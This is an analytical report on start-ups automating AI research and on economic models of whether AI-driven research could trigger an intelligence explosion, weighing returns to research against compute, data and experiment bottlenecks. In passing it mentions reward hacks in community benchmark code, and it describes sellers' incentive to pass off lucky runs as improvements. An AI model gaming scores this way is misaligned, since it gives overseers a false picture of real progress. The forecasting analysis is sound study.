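The five-minute test is Karpathy's autoresearch task, which several dozen people and hundreds of their agents had already worked on together. Their code needs about 1.3 times as much training time as Recursive's to match Karpathy's original overnight result. Recursive's gain in the speedrun is smaller, at just under 3%. The kernel result closes 18% of the remaining gap to the estimated maximum.

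Recursive carried out its own comparisons, but its precautions make its evidence the strongest of the four companies'. Before the comparison on the five-minute test, it removed minor reward hacks from the community's best code, then averaged that code's results over ten seeds. It also published code and other material from the runs.

The results still cover only a narrow kind of research. Recursive says it chose tests with clear scores, little noise and quick feedback, the conditions under which agents do best. A developer that wants a model to give better legal advice has none of these advantages. In another trial, Recursive's system started from a basic, untuned program and ended with an error of 0.9344, slightly better than the community's result. The company acknowledged that the underlying models may already have been trained on many of the public techniques, so the system may have reproduced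 them instead of discovering them.

Improvements to a tiny model may also fail to carry over to a large one. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from these contests would be useful in real training. In *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, a conference talk on Recursive's work, Socher (2026) himself distinguished short optimisation runs of this kind from research systems that truly improve themselves. Recursive has published good results on these runs, but its valuation depends on the larger goal of building such self-improving systems.

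### Mirendil

Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta left Anthropic in December 2025 to start Mirendil. Mehta had built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for AI research. Mirendil had no product when it announced $200m of seed funding at a $1bn valuation in June 2026 (The Next Web, *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI*, 2026).

In September, Mirendil was reported to be in talks to raise up to $1bn at a $5bn valuation, according to Rojas's *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (2026). The company announced on 12 November that it had raised the full $1bn, but did not give a valuation. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was $5bn, citing people familiar with the deal, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026).

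Mirendil's main product is Lor, a platform on which hundreds of agents write code and run experiments for days at a time. Users can follow each agent, stop it and examine its results. Access is by invitation and free during the trial period, according to EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026). The company has not said when Lor will go on general sale or what it will cost. It also plans to offer Fern, a model that can take in up to 10 million tokens at once, enough for several days of an agent's records.

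Mirendil (2026) reports on its own work, in which one researcher working with agents trained a coding model called Mirendil-Base from scratch in three and a half months, spending less than $10m on computing. The agents wrote more than 99% of the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed failures. The researcher chose which ideas to pursue and which results to trust.

If this account is accurate, agents can take over much of the engineering in a substantial project. The $10m covers the agents' usage, data processing and early experiments as well as the final pre-training run. It excludes pay and, it seems, the cost of developing Lor, which Mirendil's other staff presumably built. There is no comparison with an ordinary team that had the same budget, so it is hard to tell how much time the agents saved, or whether a team of ten would have produced a better model.

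The model's quality is also uncertain. Mirendil compared five models on how well they predict code from seven outside collections, and Mirendil-Base came second on average. That is a reasonable test of a model that has only been pre-trained, but it does not measure whether the model can fix a program. A model that can accept 10 million tokens may also still miss the one line in them that explains a failure.

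Mirendil intends to sell to scientists and engineers outside the large AI developers. A robotics team might use Lor to train a model that recognises when a machine is drifting out of alignment. The engineers would decide what counts as an early warning and test the model on the machine, while the agents would write the training code and run the experiments.

Such a team could also use a general coding agent from a frontier developer. Mirendil's investors argue that this option is only partly available, because Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its tools to build competing services. Matt Bornstein of Andreessen Horowitz, which co-led the seed round, concluded that "structurally, there has to be an independent company" to sell such tools. Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that such restrictions are standard in the industry and help keep advanced AI away from foreign adversaries.

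His argument is strongest for customers who want to build general models, since they would compete directly with Anthropic. A model that detects misaligned machinery probably would not compete with Anthropic. Most of the scientists and engineers Mirendil hopes to serve could therefore buy from either company, so Lor would have to be better or cheaper than a general coding agent to attract them.

### Discovery Loop

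Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals left Google in August 2026 and founded Discovery Loop. On 2 December they announced a $1.2bn seed round. The company did not disclose its valuation, although Business Insider had reported in August that it was in talks at around $10bn (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*). The company plans to automate its own machine learning work first, and other sciences and engineering later.

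Discovery Loop has not announced a product, a price or a customer, but Dean (2026) says in *Our Seed Round* that it has begun to share early results with a small group of companies. He also says that the company has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops and that, "based on various metrics", productivity per person among its 43 staff is at least ten times what they have seen elsewhere.

The number of loops doesn't show how much progress Discovery Loop has made. At the threshold used in the 100-run example, 5,000 experiments on changes that have no effect would produce about 250 apparent improvements. To show progress, Discovery Loop would have to report how many of its changes still helped in a fresh test, and by how much.

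Dean does not identify the metrics behind the productivity claim or the organisations in the comparison. Even if the figure is right, the agents may account for only part of it. The company hired a small, highly experienced team, built its own software for managing experiments, and says it already runs experiments on the scale of much larger organisations. People who each have more computing power would get more done with or without agents. A fairer test would compare two similar teams with the same computing power, only one of which uses agents.

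### Who pays for failed experiments

None of the four companies has published a standard price. Autoscience probably negotiates the fee for its managed service with each customer, and Lor is free for now. The companies will likely choose among the pricing models that other software companies use.

| Pricing | What the customer pays for | Who pays for failed experiments |
|---|---|---|
| By seat | Access for each employee | Usually the customer, if it supplies the chips |
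| By usage | Tokens and chip-hours | The customer |
| Managed service | A fee for a period or project | The seller, if the fee includes computing power |
| By result | Improvements that meet an agreed standard | The seller |

These choices matter because most experiments fail. If each of the 100 runs in the earlier example costs $1,000, the project costs $100,000 and yields three real improvements on average. Each improvement costs about $33,000, nearly all of it spent on runs that produced no improvement.

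Costs vary so much with the size of the experiment that a seller could hardly charge the same price for every one. At $2 per chip-hour, a five-minute run on one chip costs about 17 cents, while eight days on eight chips, as in Prime Intellect's longest runs, costs about $3,100. These figures exclude charges for the agent's own model. According to Prime Intellect, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, limited each agent to $10,000 for a five-day attempt at the speedrun. Anthropic spent about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, on a project in which nine of its agents worked a total of 800 hours.

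Charging per user suits research agents poorly compared with tools that people use for a few hours a day, because one employee could keep hundreds of agents running around the clock. The seller would have to limit usage or charge separately for computing power.

Usage pricing avoids that problem, but the customer pays $100,000 even in the roughly 5% of cases where the project yields nothing. The seller also has little financial reason to make the search more efficient, since every wasted run brings in revenue. Competition would limit this if customers can compare how much different agents spend to reach the same result.

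A seller that charges a fixed fee for a managed service pays for each extra experiment itself. This gives it a reason to avoid waste, but also to stop early. A contract could specify a minimum amount of computing power, but the customer would still carry the risk that nothing improves.

Payment by result moves that risk to the seller. In the example, the seller would have to charge at least $33,000 per improvement to cover its costs. A large seller could cover its failed projects with income from the successful ones, but a small seller might run out of money after a few failures.

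Result pricing also gives the seller a reason to present a lucky run as a real improvement. The customer can protect itself by keeping its own test data, letting the seller submit only a few candidates, and replacing the data once the seller has seen the scores. It should also base payment on the full model it intends to use, because a gain on a small trial version may disappear at full size. These checks may cost more than the search itself if the full model is expensive to train.

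## The case that automated research labour will speed up AI sharply

Recursive Superintelligence's goal of building systems that improve themselves rests on the old idea that AI systems that do AI research will build better AI systems, which will then do the research faster. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now use the term to mean AI speeding up its own progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less.

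*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is the fullest recent statement of this view. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, so they know the work firsthand but also have a stake in how others see it. The paper concludes from preliminary evidence that an intelligence explosion is possible. It recommends that governments prepare for one, including by finding ways to slow it.

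### How research could speed itself up

The argument starts from a shortage of researchers. Frontier developers employ only thousands, and a new one takes years to train, but a developer can run as many copies of a research agent as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

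This estimate assumes that agents as good as top researchers would need no more compute to run than today's models, and that they would use all of OpenAI's inference compute, leaving none for customers. But even a hundredth of that compute would, on the central estimate, support 200,000 agents, many times the number of human researchers. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay from February 2026, similarly forecasts that each leading American developer's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands.

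Copying agents would increase research labour once, but their discoveries could increase it repeatedly. If agents halve the computing power needed to run each one, the same chips can run twice as many. If they halve the computing power needed to train a model, the developer can train a more capable one on the same chips. Either way, the research workforce grows without new hardware and should find the next improvement sooner. Better chips could also speed up research, but chip factories take years to build, while a developer can use improved software almost at once.

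Economists made a version of this argument before research agents existed. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) explains that standard growth models have increasing returns because any number of workers can use the same idea. If a country doubles both its workers and its stock of ideas, output more than doubles. Growth has stayed moderate because a country cannot turn its extra output directly into more people. These models generally predict explosive growth if it could turn that output into more labour, as a developer might with agents.

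People who discuss this feedback often misunderstand each other because they define "recursive self-improvement" differently. Two researchers point out in a note for METR (2026) that some writers use the term for any contribution AI makes to better AI, while others reserve it for growth that keeps accelerating, or for research with no people in it. By the loosest definition, it is already happening. The important disagreement is over how strong the feedback is.

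### A model of the feedback

Most analyses use an equation that economists developed to describe research in general:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, or how much a developer can get from a given amount of computing power. If this year's methods need a third of the computing power that last year's needed for the same result, A has tripled. L is research labour and c is a constant.

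The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. With λ = 0.6, ten times as many researchers make A grow only about four times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and some steps must wait for others. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly good ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.4, each doubling of A slows growth by 24% unless the developer adds researchers.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as developers can hire. Once agents do all of it on fixed hardware, L grows in proportion to A, since software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many agents. Replacing L with A leaves:

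growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now speeds up growth by adding agents and slows it by using up easier ideas. The speed-up is larger if r, the ratio λ/β, exceeds 1, and progress then accelerates without outside help. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady rate, and if r is below 1, it gradually slows. Economists call r the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

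The table works through two cases with the same λ.

| | r = 1.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| β | 0.4 | 0.86 |
| Change in growth rate with each doubling of A | +15% | −16% |
| Growth rate after 5 doublings (start = 1) | 2.0 | 0.41 |
| Growth rate after 17 doublings (start = 1) | 10.6 | 0.05 |

In the first case, λ − β is 0.2, so each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about 17 doublings. Because each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, all 17 take seven times as long as the first. If the first took six months, growth would be ten times as fast after three and a half years.

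Taken literally, the equation then predicts infinite efficiency in less than eight times the first doubling time. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall below 1. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), notes that such growth usually bends into an S-shaped curve as frictions build up, but nobody knows when this would happen in AI research. The speed-up would hardly be noticeable if the bend came after two doublings, but would reach tenfold if it came after 17.

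In the second case, where r is below 1, acceleration cannot sustain itself, but progress could still be very fast for a while. Suppose automation multiplies research labour by 100 overnight and nothing else limits the agents. With λ = 0.6, growth becomes about 16 times as fast. With r = 0.7, it returns to its old pace after about 15 doublings, which together take as long as five did before.

### Estimates of r

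Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill's 2025 analysis for Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill needed to know how fast research input had grown and how fast software efficiency had grown in response. If input doubles twice while efficiency doubles three times, for example, r is 1.5.

The estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models use the number of published papers as a stand-in for research labour. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the range judged 90% likely to contain the true value is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The 90% ranges for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

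Paper counts are a weak measure of what happens inside a frontier developer, so Ho and Whitfill also tried data from OpenAI. OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Weighting compute at two-thirds and staff at one-third gives growth in research input of about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year over the same period, which implies an r of about 0.96. Their estimates of r therefore fall on both sides of the threshold, depending on how they measure research.

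Other estimates are also close to 1. According to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, an earlier study by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found returns of around 1.25 across several kinds of software, including computer chess. *GATE* uses this value. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reviews the same study and describes its evidence as inconclusive, but strong enough that developers should prepare for runaway growth.

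Cunningham and colleagues take r as 1 because they estimate that research effort and software efficiency have both tripled each year. But published estimates of yearly progress in software range from 2.5-fold at the frontier, for pre-training alone, to tenfold for all stages of development. If research effort does triple each year, r is between 0.8 and 2.1. Uncertainty over past progress alone could therefore change the answer.

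These estimates don't settle whether a shortage of compute would stop the feedback. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that it would in most cases if labour is a poor substitute for compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that progress might still speed up about 30-fold before that happened.

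### Tenfold in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to work out how fast an intelligence explosion might be. They average Ho and Whitfill's central values for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A then speeds up growth by 31%. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time recent software improvements have taken to double training efficiency. On these numbers, progress would become ten times as fast after about 17 months.

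The scenario requires that agents do all of the research, that r stays at this level throughout, and that no shortage of compute or data slows the work. It is conservative in one respect, since it starts from today's pace and leaves out the initial jump in speed from replacing thousands of people with millions of agents.

The weakest number in it is λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make software improve 2.6 times as fast. This is hard to believe, since added researchers normally get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call estimates of this kind unrealistic. They say there is too little data to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio between them is more reliable.

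That hope may be reasonable for deciding whether progress would accelerate, which depends only on the ratio of λ to β. But how quickly it would accelerate depends on the difference between them, which can vary widely among pairs with the same ratio. The table below keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months and changes only λ and β.

| Exponents | λ | β | r | Months to a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
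| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 17 |
| Same r, lower λ | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.39 | 37 |
| First worked case above | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.50 | 31 |
| Default values in *GATE* | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 75 |

With a more typical λ of 0.6, the same r gives a tenfold speed-up in about three years instead of a year and a half. With the exponents in *GATE*, which apply to research spending rather than to labour alone, it takes more than six years. If software efficiency only triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and every figure in the last column rises by about two-thirds. A tenfold speed-up within six years would still be extraordinary, but governments and companies would have much longer to respond than the headline figure suggests.

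### When people still do part of the work

Full automation is a demanding condition, because any work left to people limits the speed-up. Suppose agents do 90% of the work of a research project and people do the rest. Even if the agents work instantly, each project still needs a tenth of the human time it did before, so the same staff can complete at most ten times as many projects, however many agents are added. For the feedback to continue, the share left to people has to keep shrinking. Cutting it from 10% to 5% would raise the limit from ten times to twenty.

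Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which automation can overcome such bottlenecks if it advances fast enough. The model assumes that hardware research is automated as well as software research, and they acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate. The model shows that an intelligence explosion could happen even if some tasks still need humans, but it helps little in judging whether one will happen.

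Cunningham and colleagues study partial automation by asking how much a better model adds to research today. They measure models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. Their figures imply that each doubling of software efficiency raises this score by about 4.5 points. With r at 1, progress sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double the effective amount of research, which is roughly 15% more research for each point.

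One way to estimate how close developers are to doubling research effort with each doubling of software efficiency is to compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. At that rate, each doubling of software efficiency increases research effort by not quite 50%, rather than the 100% needed.

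The true figure may well be lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and faster engineers do not speed up the parts of research that depend on compute. But the 9% is an average over a period in which agents improved a great deal. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent rate would be about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. If the real gain was only twofold, the same assumption gives about 9%.

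The threshold depends on r. If r is 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold falls from 15% to about 8%, and developers would already have reached it if the 9% figure is right. If r is 0.7, the threshold rises to about 22%.

Chan and colleagues say that productivity gains from automating AI R&D have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, although newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. This rough evidence suggests that a self-sustaining acceleration is unlikely today but does not rule it out.

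Partial automation may also produce spurts of progress that die out. For example, a training run might split its computing power equally between two processes, only one of which agents can improve. Making that process ten times as efficient would make the whole run 1.8 times as efficient. Even reducing the process's computing needs to zero would only double the run's efficiency. Some processes also have a limit on how far they can be improved. Recursive's kernels already run at about 75% of their estimated maximum speed, so further work can make them at most about a third faster. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps with the harvest. Many observers think that agents so far pick only the low-hanging fruit.

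Agents might speed up software research without improving much else. A model that excels at tasks with quick, clear scores could find more efficient training methods and still give mediocre legal advice, because better advice may depend on data that agents cannot generate. Cunningham and colleagues consider such narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than broad acceleration, though a discovery made in the narrow work, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, could improve AI at everything else too.

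### Whether past research is a guide

Every estimate of r comes from research that people did, and automation would change several features of that research, including its scale. Economists have tested the equation mainly on whole economies, where the number of researchers and the level of productivity grow by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply the workforce by hundreds or thousands within a few years. The equation sets no limit on how much work can happen in parallel, so it implies that an unlimited number of researchers would make unlimited progress in an instant. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many brilliant researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version of the model that limits how much a sudden increase in research effort can achieve, but it is harder to estimate from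 data.

Copied agents may also add less than new researchers. When research grew in the past, it brought in people with different training and ideas, while agents built on the same model tend to try the same things, as Prime Intellect's contest showed. If a thousand copies have no more distinct ideas than fifty people, the λ estimated from past research is too high for agents, and so is r.

More capable agents could have the opposite effect. In the model, better software mostly means more researchers, but Chan and colleagues note that one genius may achieve what no number of mediocre researchers could. If automation produces better researchers as well as more of them, research labour could grow faster than A, and progress could accelerate even if r is somewhat below 1. Nobody has measured how intelligence converts into research output, so the size of this effect is unknown.

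Research labour grows exactly in line with A only if A measures how cheaply a developer can run its agents, but the published estimates of r for AI use training efficiency instead. More efficient training gives a developer better agents for the same money, so using these estimates in the model requires assuming that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers.

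Estimates based on the past may also attribute to software some gains that came from hardware. Developers' computing power grew enormously over those years, and some inventions are valuable only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves far more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. With hardware held fixed, agents might find fewer such improvements, which would lower r. However, most estimates cover only pre-training and omit progress in post-training and in the software around a model, so they may miss much of what research achieves.

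These errors run in both directions, and there is no good way yet to calculate their net effect. The two researchers writing for METR conclude that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Forecasters have mostly considered a sharp speed-up less likely than not. In an August 2025 pilot study cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (hardware and software efficiency combined) would triple by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, was 8%. Both groups answered before most of the recent improvement in coding agents.

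## The case that compute, data and slow experiments limit the gain

The tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues describe depends on agents never having to wait for chips, data or results. Sceptics expect them to wait most of the time. In their view, AI research is largely experimental, and someone has to train a model to find out whether a proposed change will improve a large one. Training requires chips, which a developer cannot copy the way it copies agents. A long training run takes months, however many agents the developer has. Some data comes only from the outside world, such as whether a patient recovered. Once agents do most tasks almost instantly, the tasks they cannot do determine how fast a project moves.

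### Ideas and experiments

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that a shortage of chips could limit how long automated research speeds up AI progress. They accept that a self-sustaining loop would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input, but research also needs data from experiments. If more effort is of little use without more experiments, the acceleration lasts only until the developer runs short of chips. Continuing it would then require making more chips. AI could speed up chip production too, but only if chip factories and their many suppliers used it widely. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary work. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate such work.

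They admit that their evidence is weak. Of the software fields they compare, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but a surge in investment could also have paid for more chips and more researchers at once. They add that programming libraries and AI coding tools have taken over much of the programming in research without causing a dramatic rise in discoveries. That was fair in early 2025, but agents have since taken over most of the coding at frontier developers.

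The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how readily one input can replace another. Erdil and Barnett argue that a σ of 0.7 in AI research would end a software-driven explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Their only figure for σ comes from American manufacturing, where economists have estimated it at 0.7 between labour and capital. Factories may be a poor guide to research, though, and Erdil and Barnett concede that σ in AI research could be 1 or higher.

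### More labour on the same chips

Economists often use this function for two inputs that partly replace each other:

R = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

R is research output, L is labour (human or AI), K is experiment compute, and a is the weight on labour. When σ is 1, ρ is 0 and the function becomes L^a × K^(1−a).

Suppose a is 0.5, and L, K and R all start at 1. A developer then gets ten times the labour but no more chips. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and output rises to 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5/1), or about 1.8. Adding still more labour shrinks 0.5/10 towards zero but doesn't change the other term, so output can never exceed 1/0.5, or 2.

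| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

Any value of σ below 1 puts a ceiling on output, but the ceiling's height varies enormously with σ. If σ is 0.9, the ceiling is so high that chips would not limit research in practice for a long time. The sceptics' case is strong if σ is around 0.5 or 0.7.

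The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. Ho and Whitfill used two-thirds in their figures for OpenAI. That weight lowers the ceiling from 5 to 2.6 at σ = 0.7 and from 2 to 1.5 at σ = 0.5.

If research output hit a ceiling, software would keep improving, but more slowly over time, because ideas get harder to find and research effort could no longer grow to make up for it. Whitfill and Wu worked out when the feedback would overcome this slowdown. If σ is above 1, research can eventually rely almost entirely on labour, so progress accelerates whenever r, the returns to research, exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times labour's weight has to exceed 1. With a weight of 0.5, r would have to be above 2, higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. If σ is below 1, progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu find that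 fairly implausible, since human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

These results are for a fixed number of chips, but the number is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a developer's experiment compute grew that much while its labour grew tenfold, output would rise about fivefold even at σ = 0.5. Progress could therefore still be fast, but it would depend on the supply of chips, electricity and money. Data centres also face local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

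### What four companies bought

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. The companies should have responded by using far more computing power per researcher if it can readily replace researchers' effort, or by keeping the ratio steady if every researcher needs a fixed amount.

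The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, if the price of computing halved relative to wages, a company would use about six times as much computing per researcher. Labour and compute would be strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop the feedback.

Whitfill and Wu's alternative version counts experiments instead of computing power. Models grew enormously over the decade, and if researchers have to test ideas on something close to a full-size model, each test grew too. In this version, the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run is its research compute divided by the compute it used for training. Such experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, even though computing became cheaper. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, though σ cannot be negative in theory. If σ is zero, extra researchers add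 nothing unless the company also runs more experiments.

The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in the same year is very different, with about 90% of R&D compute going to something other than final training runs. A wrong ratio would have little effect on the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption affects the alternative version most, because it fixes the number of experiments in advance, so the estimate depends largely on how headcount changed.

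The other figures are rough too. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and some wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The companies were also expanding their training runs throughout the decade, for reasons that may have had little to do with prices, so the baseline may overstate the effect of cheaper chips. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently as a check, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of that check as qualitatively similar, but the estimate moved from above the threshold of 1 to below it.

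### Getting more from each experiment

Agents could ease a chip shortage by learning more from each chip-hour, which has the same effect in the function as a larger K. With σ at 0.5, ten times the labour multiplies output by 1.8. If that labour also doubles what the developer learns from each chip-hour, output is multiplied by 3.3. When chips are scarce, the best use of extra labour may therefore be to save computing power.

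Running smaller experiments saves compute. If a trial at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, the same chips allow a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed saving does not change the conditions for an explosion, because the number of experiments would be larger but still fixed while the workforce grew. Agents would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones. More efficient training does not remove the limit either if the developer uses the savings to train a better model, because the next model will still use all the chips set aside for it, and a full-size test will need just as many.

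Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that further research could plausibly improve the methods for doing this. But small experiments may reveal little about what works as models get larger, a problem the Olmo 3 team had to work around.

Agents could also choose experiments better. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems already predict more accurately than human experts, in some situations, which research ideas will work. Suppose three of 100 proposed changes are real improvements. If an agent could discard half of the 97 useless ones beforehand while keeping the three good ones, the developer would need about 52 experiments instead of 100. Discarding nine in ten of the useless ones would leave about 13. A developer that tests every change it adopts would still need at least three experiments, so better selection could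 reduce the computing power needed by a factor of about 33 at most in this example. Developers might also turn to research that needs little computing power, or to improvements they can verify without an experiment.

### How to measure the elasticity

A developer could settle much of this by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose such a trial but acknowledge that it would be expensive. Varying the number of agents instead of people would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

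The survey would need precise answers. With equal weights, doubling labour alone multiplies output by 1.33 if σ is 0.5, by 1.41 if it is 1 and by 1.46 if it is 2. Few managers could tell these apart. A somewhat better test is to multiply the answers for doubling labour alone and compute alone, then compare the product with the answer for doubling both. Doubling both doubles output, while the product is 1.78 if σ is 0.5, 2 if it is 1 and slightly more than 2 if it is 2. This comparison works whatever the weights are, but an error of 10% could still reverse the result.

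Tenfold changes would be easier to interpret, since output would then rise by a factor of 1.8 to 4.3 over the same range of σ. Developers won't hire ten times as many researchers for a trial, but a developer could give some teams ten times as many agents. To rule out lucky results, it would have to judge those teams by improvements that hold up on a new test.

Even a good trial would measure σ at only one model size. To choose between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, developers would also have to find out whether useful experiments need more compute as models grow. Developers that have tested the same ideas at several sizes could get some evidence from their records by checking how often the idea that did best in a small test was still the best at full size, and whether this has become less common.

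### Training runs that take months

Some delays would remain even with more chips. Chan and colleagues note that frontier training runs can take three months or more. Suppose a new model needs nine months of research followed by three months of training. Agents that made the research ten times as fast would cut the total from 12 months to 3.9, about a threefold speed-up. Even if the agents did the research instantly, the developer could train only four models a year instead of one. But each model might be a bigger advance than the last, so progress could still speed up more than fourfold.

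Developers could also keep improving one model through post-training instead of training a new one from scratch. In Olmo 3, post-training took about nine of the 56 days, so a developer could complete roughly six such rounds in the time of one full run. More efficient training would also let a developer reach a given level of capability in a shorter run, but the developer would give up the greater capability that a full-length run could have produced. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much slow processes hold back progress, and say it is unclear how much these workarounds can help.

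### Data that only the world can supply

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. Experts can write new examples, but they may struggle to demonstrate good work to a model that is better at the job than they are. Developers have partly avoided this problem in mathematics and coding, where software can check a model's own attempts.

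Much of AI research gives quick, clear feedback, but a biologist may have to wait weeks for cells to grow and then get a noisy result. A shortage of data may therefore limit which fields speed up, rather than stop the acceleration.

How much data limits the gain depends on how much past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues quote the researcher Beren Millidge's claim that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". Some of those gains are hard to repeat. For example, once a developer has filtered the worst pages out of its internet text, more filtering helps little. Tasks and examples for post-training are easier to expand, and agents may be able to produce more of them. Other researchers argue that most past improvements helped models learn more from the same data, in which case data would be less of a limit.

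### Tasks that only people can do

As automated tasks get cheaper and faster, the remaining tasks take up a growing share of the time and cost. Economists call this the Baumol effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes this effect in a model where AI research consists of many tasks. In the model, better AI can do a larger share of the tasks ("capability") and does more work per chip on the tasks it can already do ("efficiency").

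An explosion needs both. If agents become more efficient but take over no new tasks, the people doing the rest hold everything up. If agents take over new tasks but become no more efficient, the developer has to spread the same chips over more work. In the model, research output can never exceed either of these limits:

people's labour + agents' labour

people's labour / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

In this formula, α (alpha) is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ (sigma) is how readily one research task can stand in for another. This σ is separate from the elasticity between labour and experiment compute. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, the value in *GATE*.

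If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited agents could raise output only about sixfold. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370-fold. These limits would fall to twofold and tenfold if doing more of one task could not make up for doing less of another. Chips also limit how many agents can run. If the agents supply only as much labour as the human staff, output can at most double, even when AI can do 90% of the tasks.

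Tadepalli estimates a return for each of two kinds of improvement, and both returns must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, because the work done per chip has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold.

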